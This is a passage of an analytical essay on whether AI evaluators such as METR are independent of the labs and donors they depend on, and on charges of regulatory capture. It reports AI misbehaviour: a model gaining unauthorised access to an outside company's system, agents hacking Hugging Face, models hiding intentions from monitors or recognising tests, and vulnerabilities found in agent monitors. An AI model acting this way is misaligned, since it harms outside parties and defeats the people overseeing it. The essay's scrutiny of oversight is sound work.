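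The published version, *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017), found the same pattern when it compared Moody's with Fitch, a third agency. It found only weak evidence that S&P favoured the owners of its parent company. A separate preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, estimated how Moody's would have rated Berkshire's companies without the tie and also found lasting ratings inflation. Moody's denied any influence, telling the Financial Times that share ownership had "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions".

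Nobody has shown that Berkshire or Davis asked for anything. Kedia and colleagues suggest that the two shareholders didn't need to, because their large holdings were public and the companies had good reason to mention them. Former employees testified that after Moody's went public, it rewarded compliant analysts with promotions, bonuses and stock options. Critics fear something similar at evaluators, where staff could guess what a donor wants without being told.

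*The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) found a similar pattern in ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. A rating agency gave higher scores to companies that shared a major shareholder with it. These companies' scores rose after a change in the agency's ownership created the tie, while other agencies' scores for them stayed the same. The study covered only one agency, and some of the rise came from companies learning through the shared owner what counted toward the agency's scores.

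The companies being rated can also be customers of the evaluator's owner. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* found that after Moody's and S&P bought two ESG rating agencies, the agencies raised the scores of their new owners' paying clients. The effect was weaker for clients that disclosed more about themselves, presumably because a generous score was easier to spot.

Berkshire and Davis owned part of Moody's, while a donor owns no part of METR and can't vote to replace its managers. Apollo Research, which now has investors, is more like Moody's in this way. But a donor can reduce an evaluator's income by ending a grant next year, while a shareholder who sells their shares takes no money out of the company.

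Moody's also had a century-old reputation to protect, which should have discouraged favouritism. One explanation for why it didn't, which Kedia and colleagues take from the legal scholar Frank Partnoy, is that regulations required many investors to use ratings from a few approved agencies. Customers therefore had to keep using those agencies whether or not they trusted the ratings. AI evaluators don't yet have this guaranteed demand, so a loss of trust would hurt them more. A law requiring labs to hire from a short list of approved evaluators could create it.

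Half a notch is too little to notice on any single bond. The researchers could detect it only because they had thousands of bonds that a second agency had also rated. AI evaluators publish far fewer reports, and two evaluators rarely run the same tests on the same model, so a bias of this size would be almost impossible to detect. The most likely harm from a donor with lab shares is probably a small, consistent bias of this kind rather than a false report.

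### Changing who pays

Several groups proposed new rules for evaluators in 2026. The mildest set, in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), would give evaluators full editorial control, make them disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and bar significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the outcome. The paper rejects a blanket ban on people with past connections to a lab as impractical.

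These are reasonable minimum conditions, but evidence from other fields suggests they aren't enough. Berkshire's holdings were public throughout the decade in which Moody's favoured its companies. Gujarat's auditors had to rotate and could lose their certificates, but 29% of their audits still contained a false pass.

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the lab they audit. It would also have audit firms avoid relying on any one client for much of their revenue. Other industries often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of yearly fees, though the paper notes that AI may need a higher cap because there are so few labs. If the same cap applied to donors, the evaluator in the calculation could take at most $4.5 million a year from one shareholder, and Epoch AI would need many new donors.

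The paper also argues that banning payment by result is not enough, and proposes research into other ways to pay auditors, such as through insurers, fees from business customers or a regulator-run fund. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk. The paper doesn't recommend any one method, since there is little evidence on which works best. It called for progress by the end of 2026, but in September Anthropic was still arranging to pay Accenture directly.

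*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. A law would make AI companies pay into a common fund, and an administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick its own. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable report or for finding more failures. Part of the fund would pay for repeating tests, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto the repeat tests.

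The plan contains most of what worked in Gujarat, including assignment, central payment and repeat checks. It leaves out the accuracy bonus, which would be hard to calculate for AI because there is often no agreed correct answer to check a report against.

Kalkar and colleagues took parts of the plan from existing bodies. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and listed companies must fund the body that oversees their auditors. The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from the US government and carmakers, and has separate committees to oversee and review the research. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on user posts, is more of a warning. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

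Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that the most intensive kind of audit, with continuous access to a lab, would cost several million dollars a year. If five labs each paid $5 million, the fund would have $25 million, less than the budget of the single evaluator in the calculation. Passing the law would be harder, and without it a lab could leave the fund after a bad report. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but Gujarat also required audits, and they failed while the plants chose their auditors.

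With a common fund, evaluators would still want money from donors with lab shares for research that the fund didn't cover, so they would still have some reason to please those donors. If evaluators disclosed their main donors' lab shares, the fund's administrator could use the money for repeat tests to pay a second evaluator, with different donors, to test the same model. With enough of these paired tests, researchers could compare the two sets of reports, as Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou compared Moody's with S&P, to see whether donors' shares affect what evaluators report.

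## METR's assessments of Anthropic as a test of independence

Nobody has run paired tests of that kind yet, so METR's published assessments of Anthropic are the best evidence on whether ties to a lab affect an evaluator's findings. If METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, or its need for access, had made it deferential, we would expect its judgments to be mild.

By November 2026, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR agreed with that conclusion every time but became much more critical of Anthropic's evidence.

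| Review published | What METR worked from | METR's view of the catastrophic risk | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and calls with staff | Very low | Some technical details of training; Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report and other materials | Very low but not negligible | Passages Anthropic cut from its public report |
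| May 2026 | The report and some nonpublic materials | Very low, though the report didn't establish it | Internal tests, monitoring data and full survey results |
| October 2026 | The internal version of the report only | Low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Examples Anthropic left out of its public report |
| November 2026 | Eleven weeks of access to data and staff | Low, though the models may have crossed an early-warning threshold | Most of the evidence METR found most informative in the wider study |

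### The reviews up to October 2026

The first report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, where sabotage means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft in August, along with a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams. METR sent back a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm.

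In one of its answers, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written-out reasoning. Such pressure matters because it may teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A deferential reviewer would probably have accepted the first answer.

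METR still had three significant disagreements with the final version. It thought the model might pursue bad aims without ever writing them down, and might recognise tests more often than Anthropic allowed for. It also thought Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with three and nine in the published version. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, which is a good result, but readers saw a better report and a milder review than the first drafts. METR could also interview only one employee to check the checklist answers. It acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

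METR (2026) handled the drafts better in March 2026, when it reviewed both the original and the revised report on Claude Opus 4.6, published both reviews, and told readers to rely on the first. It found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak and pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

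METR did not know about an incident from January because Anthropic had not noticed it. An early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside company's system during a cybersecurity test that was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic missed the incident when it searched about 141,000 transcripts. It found the incident only after staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had overlooked, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR's statement about public use was still correct, but a reviewer who relies on a lab's records can't learn from them about incidents the lab has missed. In October 2025, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

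The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

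As models become too capable for METR's tests to measure, METR depends more on what the lab tells it. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

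In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but says it did not change its conclusions.

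This review is strong evidence that METR does not simply defer to Anthropic. METR published it about four weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when donors who owned Anthropic stock had the most reason to dislike bad news.

However, METR has never publicly said that one of Anthropic's models was too dangerous to use. In March, May and October it criticised Anthropic's argument but accepted the conclusion for its own reasons. Those reasons were sensible, and METR may have been right each time. But a finding that the risk was high would be a much harder test of its independence, because Anthropic could lose a product as a result.

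### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR got much more access for its November assessment than before, but the public saw much less of the evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which Anthropic did not pay, interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models.

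Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

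The estimate depends heavily on judgment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other ways of analysing the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR also used evidence beyond the benchmarks, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". An outside statistician can therefore question the choice of benchmarks but can't check much of what led METR to settle on about two.

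METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up in its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the version METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

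METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could have redacted the private figures but evidently chose not to, so in this case it let METR publish something embarrassing.

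The main finding was less clearly unwelcome. Anthropic was two weeks from selling shares and might have been pleased to have outsiders confirm that its products were improving twice as fast. The finding also supported Dario Amodei's public argument that the industry should slow down. A donor with Anthropic shares would have had no obvious reason to want a lower number, so this assessment is a weaker test of METR's independence than the October review.

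### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

In a September 2026 essay that Gyges quotes, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the lab was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the lab trained them. Anthropic said it would start without waiting for its rivals.

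The following month, Anthropic gave six METR employees almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis these employees publish. Anthropic still had a veto over the October review, which came out five days after it announced this arrangement, because METR had agreed to the review's terms earlier.

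In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information but could not veto publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a large improvement because Anthropic can't quietly suppress a conclusion it dislikes, though it can still remove the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

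METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay by a METR staff member, had argued that outsiders generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. Cotra wrote that if evaluators publish their evidence, a lab will find it much harder to get away with hiring "overly-friendly evaluators". The November assessment falls well short of that standard, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions.

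Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and a safety group should not want to publish a guide to faster AI research, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the material from a legislature. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White replied for the company a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). She refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

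Parliamentary committees can take evidence in private, but White did not offer a confidential briefing. Anthropic could also let the AI Security Institute, which already works with it on model safety, read the redacted evidence and say publicly whether that evidence supports METR's conclusions. This would give readers a second opinion from people whose salaries don't come from METR's donors, without showing the evidence to rival labs.

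### The case that METR can't check Anthropic

Gyges published "Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?", subtitled "No," on 16 September, soon after Amodei's essay. Gyges argued that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take back. Gyges wrote that calling METR a meaningful check was so implausible that the proposal looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

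The argument about authority is the most convincing. No law requires Anthropic to admit METR, and the company could decline individual requests even during the November assessment. It could also dismiss METR after an unfavorable report, which a bank can't do to the supervisors in Amodei's comparison.

METR has described its role more modestly than Amodei did. It said some years ago that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. METR therefore did not oversell itself, but its statement also supports Gyges's conclusion. METR's main power is publicity. If Anthropic ended the access, METR could say so, and Anthropic would have to explain why it had abandoned an arrangement it had promoted. That might deter a company that cares about its reputation for safety, but it would not help much if the company thought that keeping the arrangement meant losing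 the race to build better models.

Gyges is also right that METR has few people for this work. Two and a half full-time staff can't monitor a company of about 5,300, and even six could examine only a few things. A team that size can do much better with a narrow question, as the November assessment showed. METR's $71 million in new commitments could pay for many more staff, but Anthropic would have to give them access.

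Gyges objects to the social ties that METR itself disclosed. METR had these ties when it wrote the May and October reviews, so they evidently did not stop it from publishing harsh criticism of Anthropic's evidence. They could still have affected its overall judgment of the risk, which is harder to check. METR could reduce this problem by having someone with no ties to Anthropic write that judgment.

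Free tokens are a smaller concern. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the tokens it received for the November assessment mostly to analyse data. If those tokens were for Claude, METR was partly relying on Anthropic's product to interpret evidence about Anthropic. A subtle error could favour the company without anyone intending it, so METR should repeat the most important calculations with another lab's model or by hand.

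Indirect funding is harder to assess. Some of METR's money has come from Tallinn and, reportedly, from Open Philanthropy through RAND. Comparing METR's reviews with its finances at the time provides a rough test. It published its mildest review in October 2025, when it was still looking for money for the next year, and its harshest in October 2026, after it had announced the $71 million. We would expect this pattern if worries about money had once made METR cautious.

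But there are other explanations for the change. Anthropic's models had become far more capable, so weak evidence mattered more, and METR had learned from earlier reviews. Funding also doesn't explain the May review well, because METR published it in the middle of the six months in which it raised the $71 million. Five reviews are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The reviews also can't show whether METR softened a criticism before anyone outside saw it, or which questions it never asked. For example, METR neither requested nor received permission to try Anthropic's unreleased models during the November assessment, according to Brinsa. This may be reasonable, since the assessment was about the speed of research, not any one model's behaviour. But readers can't tell whether a less friendly evaluator would have asked. METR could publish a list of its requests and whether Anthropic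 agreed to each, with confidential items described in general terms.

### METR's treatment of other labs

If METR favoured Anthropic, it should be harder on Anthropic's rivals. All five risk-report reviews on METR's list concern Anthropic, so they allow no direct comparison. The closest comparison is between two exercises in which METR staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's system and also found several. METR published both results, and its summaries are similar in tone.

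The redactions in METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic differ more. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the published version left out details of a checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato, who described the redactions on the forum LessWrong, said none of them affected METR's conclusions. Cotra thought a careful reader of METR's later investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face could interpret the incident about as well as she could, but the November assessment of Anthropic did not give readers enough to do the same.

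METR published more evidence about an OpenAI failure than about Anthropic's research, which could suggest favouritism. But data on how a lab speeds up its research could greatly help its rivals build better models, while a description of a hack only embarrasses the lab. OpenAI might have redacted just as much if METR had studied its research speed.

METR has examined several labs on the same terms once, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could decide which of its nonpublic evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the public report noted it. The four private reports would be the best evidence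 on whether METR is gentler with Anthropic, since METR wrote them in the same period and about the same risk. Each company could release its own, with trade secrets removed.

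## The charge that Anthropic and effective altruist funders are capturing regulation

Some critics make a political charge that goes well beyond doubts about METR's reports. They say that Anthropic and donors close to effective altruism fund the warnings about AI, the evaluators and the experts who advise governments, and that the resulting laws would protect Anthropic from competition.

The charge rests on the theory of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971. He argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, because each firm has a lot to gain from a favourable rule while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. One favour firms seek is a barrier against new competitors. Stigler found, for example, that in the early 1930s American states tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where railways faced more competition from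 trucking.

If the theory applies here, the rules Anthropic backs should cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic. But a company can also benefit from a weak rule that prevents a stronger one. People call both "capture", although a bill that is evidence for one version of the charge is usually evidence against the other.

### Congressional fellows and RAND

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped start. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. A fourth, who wanted the government to license AI companies, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

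American law lets nonprofits pay for such fellows, and scientific societies do it too. But a congressional watchdog told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has an interest, and pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy replied that it took no active part in choosing or placing fellows and that money did not motivate its funders. In a 2022 document, it had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also said it valued ideological diversity.

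Supporters and critics agreed that Congress had too few staff who understood technology. That is a good reason to accept fellows, but it also makes who funds them matter more, because an office without other experts can't easily check a fellow's advice.

Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. That April, a RAND researcher sent several policy groups a proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the document was not yet final and that its rules prevented funders from influencing its work. Politico later reported that RAND researchers had helped shape the requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI, according to a summary in VentureBeat's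 *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*.

The closest link to Anthropic in Politico's account was Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants and was one of Anthropic's four directors. RAND received another $10.5 million on his recommendation in the month the article appeared, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Matheny, who controlled the money, had just become a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board.

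Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. But a director has a duty to the company even without owning shares, and he was recommending money for an institution that advised the government on how to regulate that company. This seems to me a more serious conflict than the fellowships, because one person held both roles at once.

### The appointment of Paul Christiano

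In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) presented this as part of an infiltration of government by effective altruists. It also alleged "pay for play", because Moskovitz had met Biden after spending more than $50 million to help elect him. Their meeting doesn't show that Moskovitz asked for the appointment.

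Critics also objected to Christiano's beliefs. The Federalist wrote that he saw a 50% chance of AI wiping out humanity. A post quoted in The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* gave a narrower version, a 50% chance of doom once AI reaches human level. Believing that a technology is dangerous is a weak reason to bar someone from testing it.

Christiano's past roles were a better reason for concern. Anthropic's board had appointed him as a trustee the year before, and he had founded the organisation where METR began. A government tester with that history should at least have stayed out of decisions about Claude.

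### David Sacks and Anthropic's reply

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

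Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei rejected the charge within a week and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance.

Sacks's charge also appeared in a leaked draft of an executive order. The draft blamed proponents of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws in California and Colorado, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. One of those laws, SB 53, requires large developers in California to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

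Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House job. Sacks argued that a new agency would make models wait for approval while China accepted no such limits. Amodei answered that Anthropic tried to design rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage.

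Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI content. The restaurant comparison shows that regulation can leave plenty of competition, but it is weak evidence of who could enter the AI industry, because a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier lab.

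### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI made a related accusation in 2025 during its lawsuit with Musk. It suspected that rivals were behind some of the nonprofits that criticised it, and it subpoenaed at least seven of them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits called the subpoenas overly broad and a form of intimidation.

One of them was Encode, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53 and criticised OpenAI's restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI's Jason Kwon said Encode had sided with Musk in the case and that OpenAI was using the subpoenas to look for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, answered that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to the group. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reprints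 Calvin's account, in which he says OpenAI also demanded his private communications about SB 53.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether Musk was paying people who intervened in the lawsuit between them. That reason is a much weaker justification for demanding someone's private messages about a state law. A small nonprofit would have to spend time and money on lawyers to answer such a demand even if it had nothing to hide, and other groups might avoid criticising OpenAI as a result. Advocacy groups could make suspicions about their funding less plausible by publishing their main donors, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does for its grants.

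### Kevin Bass's theory of a self-financing alarm

On 14 September 2026 Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass, called for Congress to investigate what he named the "Anthropic Network". His claim that METR depends on Anthropic's share price is part of a larger theory. He argues that a rising share price makes Anthropic's early backers richer, and that they fund evaluators and journalism about the dangers of AI through groups such as the Tarbell Center. In his account, the resulting alarm creates demand for regulation and excitement about Anthropic's models, which raises the share price again.

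The first half of this loop is partly right. Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic holding has grown enormously, and their money supports evaluators and AI journalism. But Bass's argument also depends on the alarm making Anthropic more valuable, and he has little evidence that it does. Kahn reported that Gavin Baker, an investor who criticised Amodei on Sacks's podcast, thought instead that such warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder for AI companies.

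Fear of AI can also lead governments to restrict the company spreading the warnings. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. If the alarm sometimes lowers Anthropic's value instead of raising it, the loop doesn't have to keep growing, contrary to Bass's claim.

The accusation spread quickly. Three days after Bass's post, the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) followed within a week. It compared evaluators to the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation, whom it calls the "censorship industry."

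The foundation's evidence doesn't fit well with Bass's. The foundation complained that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the American government. If that money influences RAND, then RAND is less dependent on Anthropic's investors than Bass's theory suggests. The foundation also criticised the views of METR's chief executive on open borders, which have no bearing on whether METR's tests are accurate.

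### Critics on the left

Critics on the left worry more that this money will produce the wrong kind of regulation than that it will produce too much. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that a focus on extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to afford it, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

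Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought attention might be scarce because Congress would make one serious attempt to regulate AI and then move on. If he was right, a year Congress spent on future catastrophes would be lost to people whom current systems were already harming. RAND replied that analysts could discuss both kinds of harm at once, which is true but doesn't show that Congress would pass laws on both.

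Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) instead accused think tanks linked to effective altruism of using their access to the Biden White House to present AI as an arms race with China. RAND put part of the $10.5 million gift into a new centre for research on China, but funding research on a country doesn't determine what the researchers recommend.

In June 2026, The New Republic compared Amodei's proposals for regulation with oil companies' climate pledges. Those companies had endorsed distant goals, such as a global carbon tax that nobody could put into effect, while lobbying against laws that would have hurt them sooner. The article acknowledged that Amodei might sincerely believe his warnings, but described him and Sam Altman as executives who would profit from rules that preserve their business.

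The bills a company supports are a better test of the charge than its broad proposals. Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block models it considers too risky. Four months later, a leaked bill showed how Anthropic thought that power should work.

### Does the shared money mean coordination?

The funding is real, and the funders' own records confirm much of it. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, on top of Open Philanthropy's initial grant, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The same year, Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from his Anthropic shares would go to philanthropy, and that he had invested for the same reason he donated to AI safety. His promise makes personal greed a less likely motive, but his charitable budget still depends partly on Anthropic.

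Shared funding doesn't show that the recipients act together. RAND's Matheny and Anthropic co-founder Clark publicly disagreed about licensing, the policy that Raji thought would help Anthropic. Matheny recommended it to Congress in 2023, while Clark tweeted in June of that year that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

The reaction to Anthropic's leaked bill in October 2026 is even stronger evidence against coordination. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published a harsh attack on the bill, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, in which Hashim (2026) wrote that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won out over its concern for safety. Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry", though a year earlier OpenAI had suspected his group of working for a competitor.

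Calvin later published nine complaints about Anthropic, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises. They included its spending on speeding up AI research and its decision to drop commitments to slow down unilaterally. Amodei replied at length, conceding that Anthropic could have handled some matters better but defending its overall record. This exchange would be hard to explain if both men belonged to a disciplined network.

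These people do share the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments should act to prevent it. A lawmaker who hears from ten groups with the same donors may mistake their views for ten independent opinions. The groups don't have to coordinate for this to happen, and fuller disclosure of their funding would help the lawmaker discount their agreement.

### Who the rules cover

The main bills mostly burden large developers such as Anthropic and spare start-ups, so they don't support Sacks's charge. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft with binding duties for frontier developers that earn more than $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft was not Anthropic's, but SB 53, which Anthropic backed, uses the same revenue threshold for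 its heaviest duties.

The threshold doesn't remove every advantage for a big company. Suppose compliance costs each covered developer $5 million a year. Kahn reported that Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $65 billion, so it would pay less than 0.01% of its revenue. A rival that had just passed $500 million would pay 1%. The rival would be at a disadvantage, but a company training frontier models already spends so much on computing that an extra $5 million would rarely decide whether it could compete.

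Start-ups could still suffer indirectly if a rule stopped large developers from releasing models that smaller firms build on. Sacks has a stronger case here, since revenue thresholds don't protect a start-up that relies on someone else's model. Amodei has said he wants rules that leave room for open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, but whether the rules would do so depends on how they are written.

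State laws have mostly been mild. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while those close to existing industry practice had become law. So companies such as Anthropic had to change relatively little. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. If so, Anthropic was not responsible for that law's mildness, and it could help confirm this by publishing the amendments it proposed.

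Anthropic's draft bill is the most direct evidence of what regulation the company wants. Politico published the text on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic circulated it in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

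The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

Labs could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to register with the government and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. But they would certify their own competence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Much the same arrangement failed in Gujarat, where polluting plants chose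 and paid their auditors.

The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but not state laws on child safety or civil rights. Only Congress could tighten the federal rules later, because the draft would give regulators no power to do so.

The draft better fits the other meaning of capture, in which an industry gets weak rules that displace stronger ones. It does not match Sacks's description of rules so strict that only Anthropic could follow them, and OpenAI, Google and Meta would have benefited from the same high bar for blocking a model. In this case the critics on the left came closer than Sacks to predicting what Anthropic would ask for.

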